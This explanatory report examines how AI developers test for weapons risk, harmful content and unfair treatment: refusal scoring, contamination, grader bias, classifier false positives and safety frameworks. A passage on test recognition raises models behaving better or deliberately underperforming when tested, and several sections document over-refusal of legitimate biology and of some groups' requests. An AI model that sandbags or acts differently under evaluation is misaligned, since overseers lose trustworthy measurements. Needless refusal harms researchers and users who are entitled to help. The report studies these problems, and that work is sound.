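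OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of users, or 150,000 in every 100 million, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI warned that such rare behaviour is hard to measure and that the estimate could change considerably.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added the comparison that the MIT trial lacked. The study randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (p = 0.03) and spent more time socialising. Participants knew which group they were in, which could have influenced their answers.

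About 84% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity, and some said that without it they had asked other people for help. This suggests that a chatbot could make people lonelier even if they aren't emotionally attached to it, by answering questions they would otherwise have asked a colleague. Searching the logs for affectionate conversations would miss this effect.

Some evidence also weighs against treating heavy use as addiction. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies. The review concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that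 the evidence does not establish true attachment or a distinct addiction.

### What can developers measure before release?

OpenAI's preference for monitoring many manipulation risks after release is partly justified, but developers can measure more in advance than it might suggest.

Developers can measure what a model does, such as how often it appeals to guilt. They can also test its replies in simulated conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. These tests depend on someone judging what a good reply is, and the clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

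Developers can also measure immediate effects on people. Experiments like those on persuasion need only one short conversation with each participant, so a developer could run a smaller version before release. With a few more weeks, it could compare different designs. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes trials that varied how strongly a model's responses encouraged a relationship with the user. Attachment was highest at a moderate setting and lower at a very high one, so a developer that tested only the extremes could have missed the riskiest design.

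Developers can't yet replace the experiments with cheaper tests of the model alone. Akbulut and colleagues found that the link between manipulative tactics and changes in opinion was inconsistent. They had hoped the tactics might predict those changes, which would have let developers estimate the effect from the model's responses.

Rare effects are even harder to find in advance. If 0.15% of users show signs of heightened attachment, a trial with 981 typical users would include one or two of them on average and have about a 23% chance of including none. A developer would need roughly 67,000 participants to expect 100 such people. It could instead recruit lonely people, but that would expose those most at risk to a product that might harm them.

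Trials before release cannot measure effects that take years to appear or depend on millions of people using the product, such as a gradual loss of trust in news. Developers can prepare to measure these effects by surveying future users about their friendships or their trust in news before release, because this baseline is much harder to reconstruct afterwards.

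## Why can one testing method not serve all three domains?

Developers need to estimate something different in each domain. A test for weapons risk estimates the highest capability that testers can draw out of a model. A content test estimates how often the model breaks a policy, or how much pressure it takes to cause a violation. A fairness test estimates a difference in how the model treats groups of people.

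| | Chemical and biological risk | Content harm | Unfair treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity estimated | Highest capability | Rate of policy violations, or resistance to pressure | Gap between groups |
| Prompts | Expert problems that stand in for hazardous work | Hard cases and jailbreaks, plus ordinary conversations | Pairs that differ only in a sign of group membership, or realistic samples |
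| Baseline | Experts' scores, or novices without the model | A written policy | The same model's treatment of another group |
| Who can judge | A small number of specialists | Trained raters and automated graders | Anyone can calculate a gap, but judging it takes knowledge of the setting |
| Need for secrecy | High, because the questions may be hazardous | Moderate, because developers could train on the prompts | Low for the method, moderate for the prompts |
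| Most serious error | Concluding that a dangerous model is incapable | Underestimating harm in real use | Overlooking a small gap that affects many people |

Testers have different reasons for keeping tests secret. OpenAI does not publish the attack scenarios it uses to plan its biological safeguards, because the details could help an attacker, but it has shown them to a few trusted outside reviewers. Fairness tests, such as changing the name on a résumé, pose no such danger, so researchers can publish their method and let the people it concerns criticise it. They only need to hold back enough prompts to detect when a model has learned the published ones.

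### One set of answers, three results

Suppose testers give a model 100 hazardous laboratory questions. The model answers 60 correctly, refuses 30 and gets 10 wrong.

A capability tester wants to know how many of the 100 questions the model could have answered correctly. The 30 refusals are missing data, because the tester can't tell whether the model could have answered those questions. If the tester counts them all as correct, as OpenAI does, the score is 90%. If the tester leaves them out, as SecureBio does, the score is 60 out of 70, or 86%.

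A content tester counts the 30 refusals as successes and the 60 correct answers as failures, because those answers gave hazardous help. How the 10 wrong answers count depends on the policy. If it forbids any attempt to answer, they fail and the model scores 30%. If it forbids only responses that would help someone cause harm, they may pass, which would raise the score to 40%.

Now suppose that 50 of the questions came from users in each of two groups:

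| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Refusals | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Wrong answers | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Score if refusals count as correct | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A fairness tester might find that a model refused 40% of group A's questions and 20% of group B's. If these users are all scientists with good reasons to ask, the refusals may be harmful, because the model is denying people in group A help that it gives to their colleagues in group B.

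The tester would still need to check that the two groups asked the same questions, since group A might have asked about more dangerous pathogens. The sample is also so small that the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 38 points, which means the true difference could be trivial or large.

Both groups have a capability score of 90%, so counting refusals as correct completely hides the unequal treatment. It scores a user who got nothing as if they had received the same help as a user who got a full answer.

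OpenAI interprets refusals in two of these ways in the system card for GPT-6 Astra. Refusals raise the adjusted virology score. In a separate test of biology refusals, OpenAI counts safe responses, including refusals of dangerous requests. Astra scored 99.8% on the most severe prompts in that test, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra avoided over-refusing on 97.8% of harmless prompts, slightly below Sol's 98.9%. Each figure covers all prompts of one kind, so it doesn't show whether unnecessary refusals would affect some users more than others, such as people who write in a particular dialect.

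### What goes wrong when testers swap the methods

An accurate measurement can still fail to support the conclusion someone draws from it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), a paper on how models behave under test, calls this a question of inference validity. Testers who use one domain's method in another often make this kind of mistake.

An average score can hide a dangerous capability. Suppose a biology test weights ten skills equally, and a model scores 20% on nine of them and 90% on the tenth. Its average is 27%, which would be below OpenAI's 31% threshold for virology. But an attacker who already has the other nine skills needs help only with the tenth.

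An average over many attempts can mislead in the same way. If a model produces a workable design once in 100 attempts, its success rate is 1%, but an expert who can recognise the good design might need only that one. For example, Astra's average score in SecureBio's test on evading DNA checks did not show that one response had got full marks.

However, a model's best response does not establish uplift for novices, who may be unable to tell it from the other 99. Gupta and colleagues point out that red teaming can prove that a dangerous capability exists, but can't by itself establish that a model systematically helps non-experts. That requires an average across people, so testers of chemical and biological risk need uplift trials as well as capability tests.

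Looking for the worst case in a fairness test can make a fair model look biased. Suppose a model treats men and women equally, but its salary suggestions vary randomly around the same average with a standard deviation of $5,000. If a tester compares 10,000 pairs, there is about an 87% chance that in at least one of them the woman's figure will be at least $25,000 lower than the man's. The tester could publish that pair as a shocking example of sexism, even though there would probably be another pair with an equally large gap in the opposite direction.

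The worst case can also miss a real problem. If a model suggested an annual salary $500 lower to every woman, no single pair of answers would look alarming. But if a million women followed its advice and got the salaries they asked for, they would lose $500 million a year in total.

Content testers use refusals as evidence of safety, but a high refusal rate doesn't show that a model lacks a capability. OpenAI reports that Astra, with its safeguards on, refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also had the highest virology score SecureBio had seen, so someone who got around the refusals could still get expert help.

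Equal treatment also does not show that a model is safe. A model that gave men and women complete instructions for a nerve agent equally often would show no gap between the two groups.

### The case for shared methods

In their 2024 account of Google DeepMind's practice, Weidinger and colleagues argue against giving each domain its own researchers, tools and institutions, despite these differences. They distinguish established harms, such as bias, privacy violations and risks to children, from emerging ones, such as AI-assisted production of biological weapons. They found that testing for both kinds of harm involved largely the same work, although different research communities often study them.

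Much of that work is practical. Every domain needs software that can collect and store large numbers of responses quickly, and a secure way for outside experts to test an unreleased model. People who read harmful responses need protection in every domain. Google DeepMind's measures included special training, limits on working hours and the right to opt out. Building these systems and protections separately for each domain would waste money, and the smallest team would probably get the worst version.

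Researchers in different domains can also borrow each other's methods. Biologists use random assignment to test whether a chatbot makes novices better at laboratory work, and psychologists use it to test whether a chatbot makes people lonelier. Anthropic's test of political even-handedness uses pairs of prompts, much as a hiring audit uses pairs of applications. Karvonen and Marks found large gaps in hiring only after they tested models under more realistic and demanding conditions, an approach similar to red teaming.

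Knowing about other teams' past mistakes may be even more valuable. A biology team that knew about the flawed "Norwegian" and "salmon" pair in a stereotype benchmark would have more reason to check whether its own questions measure laboratory skill. If the biology and fairness teams never talk, each has to discover the same problem for itself.

Shared institutions can direct research to where it is needed. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, a panel of senior staff, reviews the ethics and safety of the company's work. When it reviewed early models that could handle images and video as well as text, it found that the company needed better ways to measure discriminatory bias in them. Researchers then adopted existing tests and developed new ones. If the council had considered only extreme risks, it might never have asked for this work.

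### Development and assurance evaluations

Weidinger and colleagues also distinguish two purposes of testing that apply in every domain. Development evaluations help a team improve the model it is building. The team can run them regularly during training, compare the latest version with earlier ones and with similar models, and change the training if a score gets worse.

Google DeepMind uses assurance evaluations to help decide whether to release a model. It runs them "at arm's length", with prompts that the development team can't see, and uses them for the most critical kinds of harm. Hiding the prompts protects against contamination, which happens when a model has already seen the test during training. It also protects against the problem described by Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

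For example, a team might find that its model suggests lower salaries to "Emily" than to "Greg", and train it on similar pairs until the development evaluation shows no gap. But the model may only have learned to treat those names alike. An assurance evaluation with unfamiliar names and jobs could show whether the improvement is general.

If the model fails the assurance evaluation, the company can easily lose this protection by giving the team the prompts it failed to help them fix the problems. Those prompts become development material, so the next assurance evaluation needs new ones.

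The people who make the decision also have to understand the scores. Before the first Gemini release, members of the Responsibility and Safety Council met to learn about the assurance evaluations so they could interpret the results when they arrived. Without such an explanation, a council member who saw that a model had refused 30 of 100 questions could easily take the refusals as good news, when they are missing data.

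Independent testing guards against a different risk in weapons testing than in the other two domains. A company that wants to release its model benefits from high scores on content and fairness tests, so it may train the model to pass them. It benefits from low scores on tests of dangerous biology, so it may not try hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. Keeping the questions secret doesn't solve this second problem, so independent testers also need a helpful-only model, enough time, and control over the prompts and tools they use.

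### Where the two views conflict

Most of the differences between the domains do not undermine the case for shared methods. Weidinger and colleagues do not claim that a single score can cover every harm, and a fairness test can run on the same servers as other tests even though it estimates a gap between groups.

Developers can even use some of the same data in all three domains. In the example of the 100 questions, a developer that saved every response and the group of the user who asked could calculate the capability, content and fairness results from the same test. If it saved only the adjusted score of 90%, it could not recover the other results.

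But sharing prompts has limits. Questions hard enough to test an expert virologist are a poor sample of what ordinary people ask, so testers can't use them to measure how often a product causes harm. Some hazardous questions also have to stay within a small group. As a partial solution, Weidinger and colleagues suggest letting outsiders check a benchmark's quality through secure systems, without giving the questions to the companies whose models it tests.

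A conflict arises if developers choose tests because they fit the shared tools. A system that marks one response at a time works well for harmful content, but unfair treatment may be visible only when testers compare responses. Besides BBQ, Weidinger and colleagues give one other example of a bias test, in which testers show a model a person's photograph and ask about something the picture can't reveal, such as their level of education. Both tests can find stereotypes, but neither measures whether the model gives some users worse help than others.

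This doesn't prove that the shared tools caused the gap, and the company may have run other tests. Weidinger and colleagues themselves warn against measuring what is easy instead of what matters. Still, an organisation that wants to use the same methods everywhere should check which harms they can't detect.

The views also conflict if a company combines its results into one safety score. If it averages a content score of 99% with a score for how far the model is below a weapons threshold, better handling of insults could cancel out an increase in the model's ability to help with a pathogen. There is no obvious way to decide how much improvement on insults would make up for that increase.

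The best arrangement is therefore to share tools, staff and lessons, but to set the quantity, baseline and acceptable limit separately for each domain. Google DeepMind's own institutions are partly specialised in this way. Alongside the Responsibility and Safety Council, it has an AGI Safety Council for extreme risks. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.)

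### Problems that affect all three domains

Contaminated tests, unreliable graders and models that recognise when they are being tested can distort results in all three domains, which supports the argument for shared research. But the same problem can make a model look safer in one domain and more dangerous in another.

Contamination, where test questions appear in a model's training data, can make the model look safer than it is on a content or fairness test and more capable than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge.

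A recent example is ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test in which models have to turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI thinks contamination may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different one from an earlier case and used that instead. OpenAI also built a version from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra succeeded only 31.5% of the time. Contamination may not explain the whole difference, because the original test gives credit for partial progress and the newer flaws may be harder to exploit.

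New questions are useful in every domain, but they are easier to write for a fairness test, where a tester can change names and occupations, than for a virology test, where each question requires an expert's time.

Graders can be unreliable because they can favour something that has little to do with the quality of a response. OpenAI found that HealthBench, a test of medical answers, can reward long responses because they are more likely to mention something on the grader's list. OpenAI now adjusts scores for length. In the version for health professionals, it subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000.

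The same bias could exaggerate a model's skill in a capability test. In a fairness test, it would matter mainly if the model wrote longer responses to one group than to another. The grader might then rate the longer responses as better even if they differed only in length.

Random grading errors make a gap between groups look smaller. In the example of the 100 questions, the model refused 40% of group A's questions and 20% of group B's. If the grader mislabelled 10% of the refusals as answers and 10% of the answers as refusals, the measured refusal rates would be about 42% and 26%, and the measured gap would be 16 points instead of 20.

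Errors are worse when they affect one group more than another, because they can show a gap where none exists. Suppose a model refuses 30% of requests in both English and Hindi. If the grader recognises every refusal in English but misses a third of those in Hindi, the measured rates will be 30% and 20%. A larger test would make this false gap look more certain. To find the error, the developer would need people who speak both languages to check a sample of the responses.

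*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models can often recognise when they are being tested. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, offers mixed evidence on whether recognising a test makes models behave more safely.

If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, the error is likely to make it look safer in all three domains. It might follow the content policy more carefully than usual, treat two job applicants more equally, or deliberately do badly on a biology test. This makes recognition more worrying than contamination, which tends to make a weapons test overstate the risk.

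Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises the test. OpenAI suggests that developers can treat a test much like a contaminated one if the model reasons about how it will be graded. But a model may recognise a test without writing this down, so a lack of such remarks is weak evidence that the result is valid.

When testing for harmful content and unfair treatment, testers can make their prompts more like those in ordinary use. OpenAI already does this by having a new model continue real conversations. Li and colleagues designed their benchmark partly to measure how easily models recognise particular tests, which could help developers find which tests most need changing.

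Realism helps less in tests for weapons risk, because a difficult virology question with ten statements to mark as true or false will look like an exam however carefully it is written. Testers could instead train a copy of the model to do as well as possible on similar questions. If the copy's score rose sharply after very little training, the original model could probably have done better all along.

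## What follows a bad result, and can a safeguard against one harm cause another?

Developers have usually committed in advance to a particular response if a model crosses a weapons threshold, but they mostly decide what to do about a bad result on a content or fairness test after they see it. A safeguard against one harm can also cause another, as when a biology filter blocks a vaccine researcher.

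### What a crossed threshold requires

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a different response for each level. If a model reaches High in biology and chemistry, the company must have security controls during development and strong safeguards against misuse before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards to require. OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

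The first test of the Critical rule came in cybersecurity. When OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra might reach that level, it encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all work in which the model used tools, and required alignment tests before staff could use it. It paused internal work that did not meet these requirements. It then released Astra with further safeguards, so reaching Critical can stop some work without preventing a release.

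A test score does not trigger these responses automatically. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller and cheaper model, exceeded OpenAI's thresholds on only two of the four High-level biology tests, but OpenAI still treated it as High.

Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to warn it before a model reaches a critical level. When a model reaches one, the company studies how close the danger is and writes a response plan. The plan usually involves safeguards, but if the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the company may change the alert threshold instead. That is sensible if the original threshold was too cautious, but it means an alert doesn't commit the company to any particular safeguard.

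Once a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google DeepMind needs a safety case to support an external release. It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model and how often similar harm has happened before. It also considers rival models, because if they are equally capable and have few safeguards, releasing another probably adds little risk. The same test result could therefore delay a release one year and not the next, although rivals do not affect the result itself, because the company measures capability against a world without generative AI.

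### Anthropic's ASL-3 and OpenAI's High designation

In 2025, Anthropic's policy matched levels of capability to levels of protection called AI Safety Levels. That May, the company activated the third level, ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model needed that level. According to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), classifiers checked users' messages and the model's replies for a narrow class of dangerous CBRN content. More than 100 security controls made the model harder to steal. One limited how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, which slows theft because a model is a very large file.

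Anthropic has since rewritten its policy around the CB-1 and CB-2 levels. It has also begun to release a single model in two forms, and the form for general use has extra biology and cybersecurity safeguards.

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. It was the first product OpenAI treated as High in biology, also as a precaution. A year later, GPT-5.6 became the first model family in which OpenAI rated the smaller, faster models High too. OpenAI fitted the safeguards to each model, giving a new kind of classifier to the two more capable ones, Sol and Terra, but not to Luna.

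Both companies had prepared safeguards in advance, so these designations seem to have changed how they released their models more than when they released them. A developer that waited for a bad result before building a classifier would face a much longer delay.

### What follows a poor content or fairness score

A poor content score can have little visible effect on a release. On OpenAI's difficult prompts about gore, GPT-5.5 scored 80.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 70.8% and GPT-5.6 Luna 58.5%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 65 prompts, and if the set is that size, Sol's lower score could easily be due to chance, but Luna's probably is not. OpenAI acknowledged that gore was an exception to the family's otherwise similar results and released all three models. It noted that ChatGPT has extra protections against gore for users it believes may be under 18.

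OpenAI also predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses with GPT-5.6 Sol. That would mean about 20,000 more violations for every 100 million responses. OpenAI concluded that the model still met its "safety bar" in this area, but did not give a number for it. It usually responds to such weaknesses by continuing to monitor the model after launch and adjusting the safeguards.

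Developers sometimes withdraw or restrict a feature after release. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the chatbot too flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them perfectly. Outside pressure can also force a change, as when X restricted Grok's image editing after the regulator Ofcom opened an investigation.

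Fairness tests have even less formal effect. OpenAI reports how much its models stereotype users based on their names, but has published no score that would delay a release. A public failure can still lead a developer to withdraw a feature. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after it produced pictures such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War.

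That failure came from an attempt to prevent a different one. Image generators often showed only white people when users did not specify a race, so Google had tuned Gemini to show a wider range of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong* (2024), the company explained that the tuning had not accounted for cases where showing a range was clearly wrong, which led to historical errors. The tuning had also made the model far more cautious than Google intended, so it refused some harmless requests.

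### How the biology safeguards fit together

OpenAI's safeguards against biological and chemical misuse have four main parts: training the model to refuse, classifiers, action against accounts, and wider access for vetted researchers. OpenAI trains the model separately from the classifiers so that they are less likely to miss the same requests. If the model and the classifiers each miss 5% of dangerous requests, 0.25% get past both when the misses are unrelated, but the full 5% do when both miss the same requests.

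Some classifiers analyze the text of a conversation. The newer kind analyzes patterns in the model's internal activity as the model writes a response. If a pattern suggests that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the response, and a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue.

OpenAI reported that its biology monitor for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the examples in a difficult test set. The figure was 87.7% for prompts and 89.7% for responses. If the overall figure counts an example as caught when either its prompt or its response is flagged, and misses on the two were unrelated, the monitor should have caught about 98.7%. The lower result suggests that some conversations are hard to recognise from either the prompt or the response.

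Account-level action is useful because an attacker would probably need help with many steps. OpenAI worries less about a single dangerous answer than about a pattern of requests. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each user, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off everyone else. OpenAI can also apply a stricter version of the model's biology rules to users it considers high-risk.

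Some of the blocked work is ordinary science. For example, OpenAI's classifiers restrict help with troubleshooting respiratory virus experiments, and a vaccine researcher may need that help. OpenAI can loosen the restrictions for such researchers through Trusted Access for Biology Research, a programme that replaced Life Science Special Access. It first checks the researcher's institution and intended use.

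The programme is for organisations, whereas individuals can apply to the equivalent cybersecurity programme by verifying their identity. A biologist at a large university may therefore get help that OpenAI denies to an equally qualified biologist who works alone. This safeguard against weapons thus leads to unequal treatment of legitimate users, although there are good reasons to rely on institutions, which can supervise their staff and answer for them.

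### Why most flags can be false

Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people if malicious conversations are rare enough. Suppose 1 in 100,000 biology conversations is malicious. A classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In 10 million conversations, the results would be:

| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |
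| Flagged | 95 | About 10,000 | About 10,095 |

The share of flags that are correct is 95 / 10,095, or about 0.94%. Only about 1 flag in 106 is a true one.

Catching more of the malicious conversations hardly changes this. Even if the classifier caught all 100, about 99% of its flags would still be wrong. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.01% would help much more, making about 1 flag in 12 correct. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 in 105,000 legitimate conversations.

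A second check has a similar effect. If it cleared 90% of the false flags and kept 95% of the true ones, about 90 true flags and 1,000 false ones would remain. The proportion of correct flags would rise to about 1 in 12, but five more malicious conversations would get through.

False flags also affect some users much more than others. A student asking about photosynthesis will almost never get one, while a scientist who works with dangerous viruses might get them regularly. If all 10,000 false flags in the example fell on 100,000 of such scientists' conversations with the model, the classifier would wrongly flag 10% of those conversations. Repeated flags would then be weak evidence of bad intent, even though account-level systems are designed to detect them. OpenAI acknowledges that action against accounts is a "coarse tool" and gives this as a reason for expanding vetted access.

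### How much legitimate biology do the safeguards block?

OpenAI and its July system card provide some evidence on refusals. These scores are for the models alone, without the classifiers:

| Model | Safe responses to severe biology prompts | Benign biology prompts not over-refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 90.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 96.1% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 91.7% |
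| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.8% | 96.4% |

GPT-5.4 was safer than its predecessor on the severe prompts but refused about 30% of the benign ones. GPT-5.5 eliminated most of those refusals with almost no loss of safety. Developers therefore face a trade-off between safety and answering benign prompts with any particular model, but better training can improve both.

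SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on, as part of an assessment that OpenAI published. Astra allowed 95.3% of benign requests, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it wrongly refused nearly five times as many. But it also refused many more of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. OpenAI reports that Astra generally refuses fewer harmless requests than earlier models, but the opposite was true in biology.

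These percentages come from test sets, and ordinary biology questions are probably easier to recognise as harmless than the questions in those sets. Anthropic has published rates from real traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues reported that their classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said it had cut false positives to a tenth of their original level. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for a later version.

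A low refusal rate across all traffic can still mean a high rate for biologists. If 1% of conversations were about biology and all the refusals were in those conversations, a 0.05% overall rate would mean refusing 5% of biology conversations.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to reduce the disruption when a safeguard flags a harmless conversation by mistake. Anthropic let users continue an interrupted conversation with an older model that posed less risk, and OpenAI offers a similar option with less capable models. This works well for simple questions, but less well for a scientist who needs the stronger model to solve a hard problem.

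### When safeguards treat groups differently

Content filters can block speech from the people they are meant to protect. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues found that a classifier associated the word "gay" with abuse because the word appeared disproportionately often in abusive comments in its training data. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English.

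Filters also affect what a model learns. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues examined a large collection of web text whose creators had removed any page containing a word on a blocklist. The filter removed 42% of documents in African American English but 6.2% of those in English associated with white Americans. A developer might use such a filter to make its model less offensive, then find in a fairness test that the model understands some dialects poorly.

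More recent classifiers have related faults. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often treated words for a group, such as "black", as signs of hate. They wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate, but missed hateful messages that avoided obvious insults. Making these filters stricter would therefore remove more legitimate speech and might still miss the subtler abuse.

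Refusals can also depend on who seems to be asking. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested this in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, presented at a conference in January 2026. They gave models ordinary factual questions with short descriptions of the user. Claude 3 Opus refused about 11% of the questions when the user was described as less educated and not a native English speaker, compared with 3.6% with no description. Claude 3 Opus dates from 2024, so these figures don't describe current products, but the same test would work on them.

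Safeguards can also protect some groups less than others. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) found that models were more willing to write harmful content about some groups than others. A developer could close that gap by making the model refuse more often for the less protected groups, but this might also block harmless questions about them, so the developer would need to measure both the gap and the refusals of harmless questions.

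### Age prediction

OpenAI's age prediction is meant to protect teenagers, but it also restricts adults who are wrongly predicted to be under 18. These adults get the teenage rules, which ban romantic roleplay and set tighter limits on sexual content and graphic violence. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that ChatGPT would use the teenage settings when there was doubt about a user's age.

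Suppose a product has 100 million users, of whom 5 million are under 18. If the system correctly identifies 90% of the minors and mistakes 2% of the adults for minors, it will restrict 4.5 million minors and 1.9 million adults. About 70% of the restricted users will be minors, even though the false-positive rate is 20 times higher than in the biology example, because teenagers are far more common than bioterrorists.

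OpenAI lets adults who are mistaken for minors correct the error by verifying their age, for example with a selfie. This can create a privacy problem for someone who used the chatbot partly because it was anonymous. Selfie checks may also work better for some people than others. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs that estimate age from a face in 2024, error rates were almost always higher for women than for men.

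### Who counts the costs?

OpenAI generally starts with strict safeguards and loosens them as it learns from real use. It did this with GPT-5.6's cybersecurity protections, which it said blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. It accepted that they would also inconvenience some legitimate users. Google DeepMind addresses this trade-off more explicitly in its framework. It wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation", but does not give a formula for doing so.

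One objection is that thresholds based on severe harm do not account for how safeguards can hinder legitimate users. OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers only damage that a model might help cause. People could also die if safeguards delayed a vaccine, but no threshold in the framework limits how much legitimate research the safeguards may block.

Developers could count these costs and still find the safeguards worthwhile. In the biology example, suppose each of the 10,000 false flags wastes an hour of work worth $100. The total cost is $1 million, or about $10,500 for each of the 95 malicious conversations caught. If a successful attack would do $100 billion of damage, the classifier would be worth its cost if each blocked conversation reduced the chance of such an attack by more than about 1 in 9.5 million.

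The result depends heavily on what the classifier blocks. An hour's delay does little harm, but losing access during an outbreak could do a great deal, and a scientist who expects to be blocked may never start a useful project. The calculation also depends on the assumption that a blocked attacker gives up. If he can get the same help from another model, the benefit of blocking him may be close to zero, while the classifier still hinders scientists just as much.

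OpenAI's published results make this calculation hard. The table on GPT-5.6's biology monitor gives the share of dangerous examples it caught, but not the share of harmless ones it flagged. To estimate the harm from wrongly blocking researchers, outsiders would need to know the share of harmless examples flagged for working biologists in particular, and how long a wrongly blocked researcher waits to regain access.

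## Does the division give each kind of harm its due?

Outsiders have to judge how seriously developers take each kind of harm mainly from what the developers publish. Weapons risk has its own rules and thresholds, but even for weapons risk, the published commitments are often vague and the test reports leave out important details.

### What the safety frameworks commit developers to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the safety frameworks of twelve developers with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, from SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% for a criterion the developer did not mention to 100% for one it covered as well as possible. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "may consider".

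| Group of criteria | Median score | Highest score | Score if a developer copied the best of its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20% and Cohere 8%, and the median was 18%. A developer could raise its score to 54% by copying the best provision any company had already adopted on each criterion.

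Two of the gaps matter most for how developers divide the risks. No developer scored above 10% for searching for kinds of risk that aren't already on its list, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they leave some known risks out. Stelling and colleagues criticise OpenAI for publishing five criteria without showing why the excluded risks don't meet them. The criticism is fair about discrimination but a little harsh about persuasion, which OpenAI gave reasons for dropping.

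All twelve also scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for example, doesn't specify what chance of such harm the company would tolerate.

The scores measure what developers have promised, not what they do. A company could score well even if it broke its promises, and one with a short framework would score badly even if its private practices were good. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. The criteria also don't test whether a threshold is too high to be useful. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third, but the researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks since the assessment, so their scores are out of date.

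### How well developers report their biology tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out what a developer should publish about its chemical and biological question sets so that outsiders can judge them. It has 28 criteria, such as giving an example question, reporting how human experts performed, and stating what result would rule a dangerous capability in or out. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion by fully describing a useless test.

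Some of these details could help an attacker, so the standard allows developers to leave them out if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and stating what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong. The reports met fewer criteria for individual tests than this combined total suggests. For any one test, for example, the Gemini report met at most 5 of the 19 criteria that applied.

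Missing details can change what a result seems to mean. On SecureBio's usual virology test, in which the model selects all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and the older o1 scored 35%. OpenAI reported results from an easier version, in which the model picks one answer, and both models scored 59%. A reader would conclude from those results that o3 was no better at virology. But 59% may have been close to the highest score a model could get on the easier version, and OpenAI's report did not warn readers about this.

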